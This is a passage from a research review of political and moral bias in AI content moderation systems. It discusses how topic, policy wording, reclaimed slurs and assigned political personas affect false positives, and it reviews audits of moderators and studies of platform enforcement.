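| Politics, a Republican | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

All three models made more false positives with the politician than with the colleague, and more with the Republican than with the Democrat. Naming a Republican more than doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's false positive rate, to 2.14%. In 5,000 comments, GPT-4 Turbo made six more false positives with the politician than with the colleague, and eight more with the Republican than with the Democrat. These differences are too small to be sure of their direction.

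Wang and colleagues attribute the result to topic, but their introductions also vary the speaker, who is a Democrat, a Republican or a politician in "a discussion about politics". If only the topic mattered, all three introductions would have had about the same effect. But GPT-4 Turbo's rate did not change when the speaker was a Democrat, so at least part of the "politics" effect probably comes from who is speaking. Testing an introduction with "someone" in a discussion about politics would separate the effect of the topic from that of the speaker.

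All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the moderators that platforms use now. The study also gives no clear basis for predicting how newer models would behave, since the larger models made fewer mistakes but GPT-4 Turbo had sharper associations than the two weaker models. Wang and Song's 2026 test suggests that newer models can still react to which group a sentence mentions, but it did not vary the topic.

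Newer models seem good at recognising the moral content of a text whatever surrounds it. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions, such as an unrelated story before the case. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a model can identify an appeal to authority equally well in any context and still be slightly more likely to flag it in a political one. Comparing the lists for similarity would also probably miss effects as small as those Wang and colleagues found, which changed the verdict on about one comment in 100 at most.

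### How topics could produce a moral value skew

A model may link appeals to authority, loyalty and liberty to politics more often than it does appeals to care. In the word lists that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the words for authority include "police", "illegal" and "overthrow", and those for loyalty include "homeland", "nation" and "unpatriotic". In a trained tagger from *MoVa* (2025), "police" has the second-highest weight of any word for authority, after "respect", and "president" has the fourth-highest. The word lists don't cover liberty, but people who appeal to it often complain about governments, as the resident in the slot-machine dispute did.

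The election study offers some support for this link. Cao and colleagues found that the issue under discussion strongly affected which foundations were prominent in toxic posts, while posts from the left and the right often relied on the same ones. Toxicity was most intense on identity-related issues. A moral appeal that people use mostly when discussing those issues would attract more flags even if the moderator ignored moral content.

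Suppose a moderator doesn't react to moral appeals at all, but wrongly flags harmless posts more often if it associates them with politics. The skew between liberty and care is then

$$D = (p_{\text{liberty}} - p_{\text{care}}) \times \Delta$$

where *p* is the share of permissible posts with each appeal that the moderator associates with politics, and *Δ* is the resulting rise in the false positive rate. If the shares are 80% for liberty and 20% for care, and *Δ* is the 0.90 points measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the skew is 0.54 points. The moderator would wrongly flag about five more liberty posts than care posts per thousand. With GPT-4 Turbo's figure of 0.26, the difference would be fewer than two per thousand. The shares are invented, and *Δ* comes from a single sentence placed before a comment, so a post that is itself about politics could produce a larger or smaller effect.

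The cause of the skew would be hard to find. In the earlier example of the forum that over-flagged posts about crime, an auditor could see the topic of each post and adjust for it, but short posts often leave the topic unstated. "Decent people respect that" and "Think of the kids" could come from almost any discussion, so an auditor might put them in the same topic category. But the moderator might associate the first with a political argument and the second with a chat between parents. The auditor would then find a gap between posts within that category and wrongly conclude that the moderator penalises appeals to authority.

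Word associations could also lead a moderator to flag appeals to care. The word lists for care include "genocide" and "brutalize", so a moderator might flag a plea for victims as violent content. A skew caused by words and topics therefore need not follow the usual division between care and fairness and the values of loyalty, authority and sanctity.

An auditor who found a skew against authority and loyalty could not tell from the skew alone whether the moderator associates these appeals with politics or gives them little moral weight, as the models that Kirgis tested did on average. To find out, the auditor could take matched pairs of authority and care posts and put the same introduction before both versions, such as "At a town meeting about slot machines, a resident commented:". If the gap between the versions disappears, it probably came from different contexts that the moderator associated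 with the two appeals, and platforms could reduce it by showing the moderator the thread that each post came from. If the gap remains, the cause is more likely to be the appeal itself or the words that express it.

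## The effect of policy wording and assigned viewpoints

A text can break one moderator's rules and be acceptable under another's. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderators on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. Llama Guard 3, the predecessor of Llama Guard 4, flagged 28% of the annotations, compared with 2% for OpenAI's endpoint and 1% for ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category for banned financial, medical and legal advice that the other two systems lack. Counsellors often make suggestions that resemble such advice. Without this category, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3%.

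The extra flags did not make Llama Guard much better at telling harmful from acceptable responses. It flagged 34% of the therapists' responses that humans had labeled harmful, while OpenAI's endpoint flagged 9% and ShieldGemma 3%. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful responses it flagged and the share of acceptable ones it passed, was only 0.51, so it must also have flagged about 33% of the acceptable responses.

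A category like this could cause a moral value skew even though it has nothing to do with morality. In the slot-machine dispute, a resident might write, "Those machines ruin families. If your husband plays, put the house in your name now." This is an appeal to care that contains legal advice. If people who appeal to care give advice more often than people who appeal to authority, the category will flag more posts that appeal to care. An auditor using Meta's categories would count those flags as correct, but one using the rules of a forum that bans only threats and hate speech would count them as mistakes.

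### Moral concerns in harm categories

The default categories listed in the documentation for Meta's Llama Guard 3 mostly concern violence, sex and crime. Meta doesn't relate them to moral foundations, so the matches in this table are interpretations.

| Foundation | Closest categories | Something no category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, self-harm, weapons | Mocking a neighbour's divorce |
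| Fairness | Hate, intellectual property, fraud (a non-violent crime) | Praising a boss who promotes only friends |
| Loyalty | None | Cheering for the enemy in a war |
| Authority | Non-violent crimes | Insulting a mayor or a parent |
| Sanctity | Sexual content | Ridiculing a religious ritual |
| Liberty | Kidnapping and human trafficking | Demanding that the state close a newspaper |

Care has the most categories and loyalty has none. Religion appears in the hate category only as a characteristic of people, so the category protects worshippers but not their rituals.

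The categories list things a post must not do, and a post can appeal to any moral concern without doing them. So a moderator won't necessarily flag appeals to loyalty more or less often than appeals to care. But some appeals come with a demand that breaks a rule. "Keep your machines running, whatever the council says" appeals to liberty and may count as encouraging a non-violent crime. A resident on the other side could demand that the council shut down the local paper for defending the arcades, and no category would apply.

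The false positive rate cannot measure this kind of imbalance. If the post about keeping the machines running breaks the rule, a moderator that flags it has made no error. To find out whether the rules themselves favour some moral concerns, an auditor would have to compare the rules with what users think a platform should ban.

Small differences between lists can also determine whether a comment counts as a violation. Llama Guard's hate category protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race and sex, so calling councillors "petty tyrants" doesn't violate it. OpenAI's endpoint has a separate harassment category, which Chance and Chang quote as covering harassing language "towards any target", so the same insult could plausibly fall under it.

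### Adding detail to a policy

Platforms that use a general model can write their own rules, and longer rules seem to reduce over-flagging. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The models received a one-sentence definition of each label, either alone or with the reasons for the policy, detailed rules, or both.

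Given only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flag rates and improved F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons for the policy helped less.

The definition of "rude" covers disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", which could easily include "Petty tyrants, the lot of them." But the detailed rules exempt harsh posts that make a substantive criticism without intending to attack anyone. For the "intolerant" label, they also exempt harsh political criticism. A moderator that reads these exceptions has a reason to allow the post about the council.

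The details for the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" are all exceptions, so they would be expected to reduce flags. Details that listed further offences, as another platform's might, could increase them. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for these labels, so Majumdar and colleagues drew on phrases in its transparency report.

Even with the full policy, the models made many mistakes on randomly chosen posts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model, missed a third of the violations, and 45% of its flags were wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 42% of the violations, and 69% of its flags were wrong. Because fewer than 3% of these posts break a rule, these wrong flags affected only about 1.5% and 3% of the posts that followed the rules, respectively.

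Two models can also apply different parts of the same policy. Gemma 4 sometimes labelled a post "rude" that Qwen3.5 considered safe. When Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to quote the rules behind these decisions, Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition of "rude", while Qwen3.5 more often quoted the exceptions. Across the whole set of posts that Bluesky had moderated, each model never quoted about half of the policy's 177 rules. Quotes given after a decision may not reflect how the model reached it, but the pattern suggests that including an exception in a policy does not guarantee that a model will use it. Two researchers who reviewed the rude-or-safe disagreements agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them, so the right answer was often not obvious.

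This leaves room for a moral value skew. A model might exempt harsh posts about harm to children as substantive criticism but label equally harsh posts about town hall "rude". Majumdar and colleagues did not test for any systematic bias.

Showing a model past decisions in place of detailed rules can increase false positives. When the prompt included moderated posts similar to the one under review, the average false positive rate on random posts was 28.7%, compared with 13.6% when the prompt included typical examples of each label. Across all tests with examples, 43% of the false positives were for rudeness. A harsh but permissible post may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged if the most similar past posts are abusive.

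Changing the rules also affected Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own categories. Majumdar and colleagues gave it 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. The model flagged 15.3% of them under Meta's categories and 4.5% under Bluesky's policy. Some of the posts flagged under Meta's categories may have broken Meta's rules, because the researchers judged the posts only by Bluesky's. But Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta made Llama Guard 4, flagged just 2.0% under Bluesky's policy, so changing the rules did not remove all of Llama Guard 4's over-flagging.

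### Changing the criterion for a violation

A precise rule is of little use if the model applies a different one. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models the same texts under three rules, one at a time:

- The appearance rule bans texts in which offensive or other sensitive language is explicit, severe, repeated or dominant.
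- The intention rule bans texts whose author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- The demonstration rule bans practical instructions for such behaviour.

Someone who asks how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule, because the question contains no instructions.

Existing datasets have no separate labels for these rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and used formulas to turn the ratings into labels. A text breaks the intention rule if

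$$f_{\text{harm}} > 3, \qquad f_{\text{support}} > 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{support}} - f_{\text{distance}} > 2$$

where the three ratings measure how far the text concerns harm, how strongly the author supports what it describes, and how far the author keeps a distance from it. A post that quotes a threat in order to condemn it might score 8, 1 and 9, and would pass. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched the labels in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

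On comments from news sites, the models applied the appearance rule correctly only 57–63% of the time. Most of their errors were false positives, often on mild, joking or quoted language that the rule permits. Accuracy under the intention rule was higher, at 75–92%, partly because few comments broke it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, missed 75% of the violations.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at texts that break one rule but not another, and counted how often a model judged a text correctly under both rules. With the appearance and intention rules, the models did so for 42–74% of such news comments. With the intention and demonstration rules, they did so for only 6–17% of such messages that people had sent to a chatbot. Random guessing would be right under both rules 25% of the time. The models did worse than that on the chatbot messages because they often gave the same answer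 under both rules, which must be wrong for one of them when a text breaks only one.

Of these errors, over-flagging harsh language is the most relevant to moral appeals. If a model reacts to harsh words regardless of the rule, it might flag "Gambling is filth and it rots the soul" even on a forum that bans only the encouragement of harm. Zhang and colleagues did not sort their texts by moral appeal, so this remains a prediction.

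### Definitions of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test of policy wording, because members of a targeted group may use a word affectionately that others use as an insult. Chance and Chang's audit covered four general models, four dedicated moderators and Perspective API, using 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed uses.

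Agreement between the systems and the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every post containing a reclaimed use. Its developers built it mainly to screen chatbot requests, so social media posts were outside its usual task.

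Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderator and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts, and the models restated the definitions whichever verdict they gave. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common in explanations of why a post was reclaimed, and "reclamatory" became one of the most distinctive words in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

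Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the added sentence lowered violation scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 would now score 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5, and correctly be allowed. A derogatory post that had scored 0.55 would now score 0.49 and also be allowed. For the slur reclaimed by Black communities, the reductions were almost equal (0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones), so the model had mostly become more lenient and was hardly any better at distinguishing the two uses.

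According to Chance and Chang, the definitions fell short because they cannot supply the missing context. They explain what reclaimed use is, but recognizing it also depends on who is speaking and how that community uses the word, and a short post may reveal neither. The audit tried only one set of definitions, so other wording might work better.

An exception for criticism of officials might work better, since a reader can usually tell from the text that a post is about the council. But it could still fail as ShieldGemma's did, by lowering the scores of threats against councillors as much as those of harmless complaints. The false positive rate for liberty posts would then fall, but more abuse would get through.

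Chance and Chang conclude that prompts cannot steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard at all, which seems too strong for Llama Guard 3. Meta states that developers can rewrite the category descriptions in its prompt, and Majumdar and colleagues reduced its successor's false positives by doing so. But Kim and colleagues got no reliable results when they gave moderation models one another's categories. They note that classifiers like OpenAI's endpoint kept to their fixed categories.

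### Moderators with political personas

A prompt can also give the model a persona, such as the expert content moderator in Majumdar and colleagues' prompt or someone with a particular political identity. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) measured how much political personas change moderation decisions.

The researchers started with 200,000 synthetic persona descriptions. Six open models answered the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, in the role of each persona. The test places the answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers selected 400 personas with extreme positions, either 100 from each corner of the resulting map or 200 from each end of the economic axis. The model then judged the same content in the role of each selected persona.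 Three text models judged 10,000 statements, some of them hateful towards groups such as women or Muslims, and 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Three models that also process images judged 458 memes.

Assigning a persona barely changed accuracy for five of the six models. Llama 3.1 70B classified 78.0% of the statements correctly without a persona and an average of 78.3% with one. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small image model, whose accuracy on the memes fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

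Although the averages were similar, the personas differed in strictness. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the statements under left-libertarian personas and 31.5% under right-authoritarian ones. Left-libertarian personas had the highest flag rate in five of the six models, although the gaps were mostly smaller than Llama's. "Libertarian" here refers to a position on social questions, not opposition to moderation.

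The stricter personas caught more hate but also produced more false positives. Llama 3.1 70B found 83.5% of the hateful statements under left-libertarian personas and 73.8% under right-authoritarian ones. Only about half of its flags were correct in either case. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless statements under left-libertarian personas and 20% under right-authoritarian ones.

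On the political posts, the effect depended on the target. The table shows the share of hateful posts that Llama 3.1 70B detected, followed by the odds ratios for all three text models.

| Target of the post | Left personas | Right personas | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen2.5 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
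| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.92 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

The odds of detection are the share of posts detected divided by the share missed. An odds ratio divides the odds under left personas by the odds under right ones. For posts attacking Democrats, it is

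$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.649 / 0.351}{0.490 / 0.510} \approx \frac{1.85}{0.96} \approx 1.92$$

The ratio is above 1 when the model detected more of the posts under left personas and below 1 when it detected more under right personas. Reading it as a comparison of rates would exaggerate the difference, because 64.9% is only about 1.3 times 49.0%.

In the two larger models, left and right personas were each better at detecting hate against their own side, which Civelli and colleagues call "defensive bias". Llama 3.1 8B instead detected more hate of every kind under left personas.

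Dividing a model's odds ratio for Democrats by its ratio for Republicans removes this general strictness and leaves the partisan difference. The result is about 3.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.6 for Qwen2.5 32B and 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the bias grows with model size, but only the two Llama models belong to the same family, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

All 688 political posts were hateful, so the results show which hate the model missed but not which permissible posts it wrongly flagged. In the University of Queensland press release *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), one of the researchers says that the models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. The political dataset cannot support that claim because it contained no permissible criticism. The posts also differed in whom they attacked, and Civelli and colleagues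 did not sort them by moral appeal.

The personas were synthetic and chosen for their extreme positions, so a milder viewpoint would probably have less effect. All six models were open, and commercial moderation systems may respond differently. The experiment shows that an assigned viewpoint can change moderation decisions, but it doesn't show which viewpoint, if any, a model applies when the prompt assigns none. A model's answers to moral questionnaires without a persona don't show this either. To find out, researchers would have to test its moderation decisions without a persona, on permissible posts as well as hateful ones.

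## Audits of moderators on political content

A politically biased moderator can fail to protect a group, for example by allowing insults to Christians, or suppress permissible speech, for example by flagging harmless posts about Christianity. It can do either without the other. In their persona experiments, Civelli and colleagues assigned the moderator a viewpoint. Several audits have looked for political bias without doing so, but none sorted posts by moral foundation.

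### The same insult to different groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million English sentences built from templates. Most were hateful sentences that began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, often followed by a call to harm or exclude the group. The researchers used the same 7,668 hateful sentences for each group. No human raters judged the sentences, so the researchers' design determined which ones counted as hateful.

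The table shows the average hate score, from 0 to 1, that six of the systems gave to attacks on two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

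All six gave higher scores to attacks on Christians. This is hard to reconcile with a general bias against conservatives, but it is weak evidence of the opposite bias, because hate speech rules usually protect religion and often leave out political views. Across all seven systems, attacks on religious groups averaged 0.737 and attacks on ideological groups 0.557. The gap between the two groups in the table varied greatly by system, at 0.03 for Mistral's endpoint and 0.40 for OpenAI's.

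Every system except Perspective also gave a yes-or-no verdict. To find the score at which a system's verdict changes, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a logistic curve for each group *g*:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid s,g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_g+b_g s)}}$$

Here *s* is the system's score, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit its verdicts. The decision boundary, −*a*/*b*, is the score at which the probability of a flag reaches one half. If *a* is −8 and *b* is 20, the boundary is 0.4.

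Mistral's moderation endpoint had a boundary of 0.629 for every group, and OpenAI's had a boundary of about 0.40 for every group. The general models' boundaries varied by group. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Mistral Large would therefore probably flag a sentence scoring 0.45 if the target was Christians but not if the target was Asians.

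To compare how a system treats two groups, an auditor has to count the flags for each, because flags depend on both the boundary and the scores. A lower boundary for one group may not produce more flags, since the model may also give sentences about that group lower scores. Treatment can also be unequal when the boundary is the same. OpenAI's endpoint used one boundary for attacks on Christians and on "woke people", but scored the attacks on Christians almost twice as high.

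Fasching and Lelkes also tested favourable sentences. Most systems gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, compared with 0.02 for OpenAI's. The researchers count such high scores as false positives, although many forums would ban praise of white nationalists. Because the audit did not have people judge the sentences against a written rule, it can show that systems disagree but often not which one is wrong.

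In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared "uncensored" models, which have little safety training, with more heavily aligned ones on explicit and implicit hate speech. The aligned models were more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%, and political personas influenced them less. All the models struggled with irony and were overconfident, so a platform could not rely on their stated certainty. Their accuracy also varied between targeted groups. The comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim attribute the differences to censorship as companies deploy it.

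### Wrongly flagged texts about religion

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of how moderators treat permissible content. The team ran five systems on 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer ones, mostly plots of films and television episodes. They used human labels for toxicity or hate to decide which short texts were acceptable, and counted a plot as acceptable if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

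They then divided the false positive rate for texts about each identity group by the rate for all texts. A ratio of 2 means a system wrongly flags texts about that group twice as often as texts in general. The table gives the ratios for the three systems that return verdicts. The last two columns come from short phrases that differ only in the identity word.

| System | Christian, all short texts | Non-Christian, all short texts | Christian, matched phrases | Non-Christian, matched phrases |
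|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 1.23 | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama Guard | 0.70 | 2.05 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Claude | 0.93 | 1.80 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"Non-Christian" texts here are those about Islam, Judaism and other religions. Llama Guard's overall false positive rate on the short texts was about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 14% of the acceptable texts about Christians and 41% of those about other religions. Proebsting and colleagues give Claude's overall rate as 60%, but that would put its rate for non-Christian texts above 100%, and their counts imply about 30%. Some of Claude's flags may also have been correct under Anthropic's prompt, which included instructions to block harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories. The human labels did not cover these categories.

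The high ratio could reflect over-flagging of religious minorities, of their critics or of both, because the tags record what a text mentions, and its author may be hostile to the group. One comment that Claude wrongly flagged argues that sharia law is incompatible with American culture. Another, flagged by OpenAI's endpoint, suggests that Islam is to blame for terrorism. Both raise the false positive rate for non-Christian texts because they mention Islam, although a conservative critic of Islam could have written either one.

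The matched phrases remove most of this ambiguity because the surrounding words stay the same. The gap almost disappears for OpenAI's endpoint, which suggests that most of it came from the rest of the text. But OpenAI had trained the endpoint on similar templates, so it may do worse on unfamiliar sentences. A gap remains for Llama Guard and Claude, and it must come from the identity word.

Llama Guard's ratio was nearly the same for short texts about white people (2.33) and non-white people (2.27), while Claude's was higher for those about white people (1.97, compared with 1.25). The results therefore do not simply divide majorities from minorities.

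For each system, Proebsting and colleagues also read 50 short texts that it had wrongly flagged or given a high score. Politics came up in 42 of the texts for OpenAI's endpoint, 35 for Claude, 26 for Llama Guard, 25 for Google's moderation service and 6 for Perspective. They did not count how often politics came up in the acceptable texts that the systems passed, so these totals do not show that political texts are more likely to be flagged.

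### Comments under German party videos

The German study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* lets readers compare a model's labels with people's for each party. Its comments come from the official TikTok accounts of six parties, between January 2024 and September 2025. Crowd workers and language models answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants in a derogatory way. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. The table gives the share of anti-immigrant comments among the 5,000 that the crowd workers labelled.

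| Party account | Comments | Crowd | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 622 | 20.7% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Greens | 229 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 844 | 21.6% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| FDP (pro-market) | 78 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 37.2% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 1,435 | 24.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| AfD (far right) | 1,792 | 23.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% |

The crowd found 1.7 points more hostility under AfD videos than under SPD videos, a difference that could be due to chance, while both models found more under the SPD's. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.4 points above the crowd's for both the CDU/CSU and the SPD, 4.8 points above it for the AfD and 3.5 points below it for the Greens. Qwen3.5's rate also exceeded the crowd's most for the CDU/CSU and the SPD. If the models were simply biased against the right, their rates should have exceeded the crowd's most for the AfD.

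These rates are weak evidence of how the models treat each party's supporters, because opponents also comment on party videos. The crowd labels are also an uncertain reference. Each of 3,800 comments had only one annotator, and the strictest annotator called 36.9% of comments anti-immigrant, compared with 17.5% for the most lenient. The sample over-represents comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled anti-immigrant under a different prompt. The crowd confirmed only 49% of those labels, so the models' excess is probably larger here than it would be in a random sample.

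The clearest disagreement was about border control. In comments on this topic, four versions of the labelling procedure, two for each model, all found 45 to 63 percentage points more hostility than people did. An expert who relabelled 120 comments from all topics disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29. In 26 of those cases, Qwen3.5 had labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not. The expert described some of these 26 comments as taking a restrictive position without clearly disparaging immigrants.

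However, the models may have been following their instructions. The second question listed demands for stricter borders among its examples of derogatory portrayal. A literal reader would count "Check every passport at the border" as hostile, while the crowd and the expert seem to have looked for contempt towards immigrants. Demands for border checks often appeal to authority or loyalty, so such a rule could make even a moderator that applied it perfectly flag more of these appeals.

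### Changes from month to month

Most audits test a system once, but companies can change it soon afterward. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a tool that repeats the same test at regular intervals. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia texts about 421 topics, in English and in Chinese translation. The tool asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each text, and also submits them to OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

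The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced. Without an announcement, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more texts about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing some texts about medication abortion in early September. That month Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends abortion drugs by post, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

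Only the study's tests of OpenAI's endpoint resemble ordinary moderation, because a chatbot's refusal to repeat an encyclopedia article is a different decision from flagging a user's post. Tests with neutral articles also can't show whether a system treats arguments for abortion differently from arguments against it. The study's main lesson for moderation is that an audit from July may no longer describe the system in September, even if the company has announced no change.

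### Unequal enforcement and unequal rule-breaking

The dispute over political bias in moderation is older than language-model moderators. Many American conservatives believe that platforms remove their posts and suspend their accounts unfairly. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of "technology platform censorship", and officials in the Trump administration accused a "censorship cartel" of suppressing political speech. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviewed eight years of research and found little evidence that platforms treat conservatives unfairly. Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that was preparing its own response to the commission.

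The best-known study in Macpherson's review is *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. The review mistakenly places the study on Facebook. According to a summary on the news site Slashdot, Twitter suspended Trump supporters 4.4 times as often as Biden supporters. But Trump supporters also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, and the researchers found similar patterns in data from 16 countries.

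A neutral policy can produce such a gap if one side breaks the rules more often. The Oxford Internet Institute therefore notes in its press release on the study that unequal sanctions are not in themselves evidence of biased policies. They also don't show that a policy is fair, because a platform could be too strict with one side even when rule-breaking is unequal. To test for bias, researchers have to compare people or posts that broke the rules to the same extent.

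A 2020 study of YouTube comments, also in Macpherson's review, found that YouTube removed comments under right-leaning videos more often, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for extreme content, misinformation and signs of unpopularity such as dislikes. The result depends on whether those measures are fair. If fact-checkers were biased against the right, adjusting for their verdicts would hide the bias.

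### The objection that the rules are slanted

Critics can accept that conservatives break the rules more often and still object to the rules themselves. When the libertarian magazine Reason compared JD Vance's complaints of bias with Mosleh and colleagues' findings, it expected readers to dispute the category of "misinformation" itself.

The researchers had partly anticipated this objection by having politically balanced groups, and panels made up only of Republicans, rate the trustworthiness of the news sites. Conservatives shared more low-quality links by either standard. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) also avoids professional fact-checkers. It uses Community Notes, a program on X in which a note needs agreement from users with diverse views. These users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and a larger number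 of Republicans on the platform did not explain the difference.

These checks address the charge that left-leaning judges decided what was false, but not the choice of which offences to punish. Macpherson notes that during the pandemic and the 2020 election, platforms treated bodies such as the World Health Organization and local election offices as authoritative. Users could therefore break a rule by contradicting them. Someone who thinks a health agency was wrong about masks will regard that rule as biased even if the platform applies it evenly, and comparing error rates cannot settle that disagreement.

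Using a language model as the judge could bring back the problem the Republican panels were meant to solve. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. It also warns that many findings about models' politics are unreliable, and that the direction of a model's political leaning can depend on the topic.

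The evidence favors unequal rule-breaking over biased enforcement as the explanation for the gap in Twitter suspensions in 2020. That conclusion may not hold for language models that judge hate speech or harassment in 2026, because the evidence on Twitter and X mostly concerns misinformation, and companies at the time used both software and human reviewers. A direct test, which none of the audits described here performed, would have a politically balanced panel apply a platform's rule to posts from both sides. Researchers could then compare how often a moderator flags posts from each side that the panel considers permissible.

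### From party to moral foundation

If such a test found that a moderator wrongly flags more posts by conservatives, that would not by itself show that the moderator is biased against appeals to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Conservatives endorse these appeals more than liberals do on average, but people on both sides use every kind of appeal. The invented posts below take opposite positions on border policy, and each position comes with an appeal to care and an appeal to authority.

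| Position | Appeal to care | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter borders | "Smugglers are killing people out there. Close the border and save lives." | "The law is the law. Close the border and enforce it." |
| More open borders | "Those families are running for their lives. Let them in." | "The judge ordered a stop to the raids. Agents must obey the court." |

Real posts mix party and morality in the same way. Llama Guard wrongly flagged a comment in Proebsting and colleagues' data that accuses Hillary Clinton of smearing women who reported abuse. The comment attacks a Democrat by appealing to care. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged a defence of Black Lives Matter that appeals to liberty from the left, quoting Martin Luther King saying that oppressed people must demand their freedom.

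Even a large moral value skew may therefore produce only a small gap between parties. Suppose all permissible posts appeal to either authority or care, and a moderator reacts to nothing else. The difference between the parties' false positive rates is then

$$G=(q_{\text{con}}-q_{\text{lib}})\times D$$

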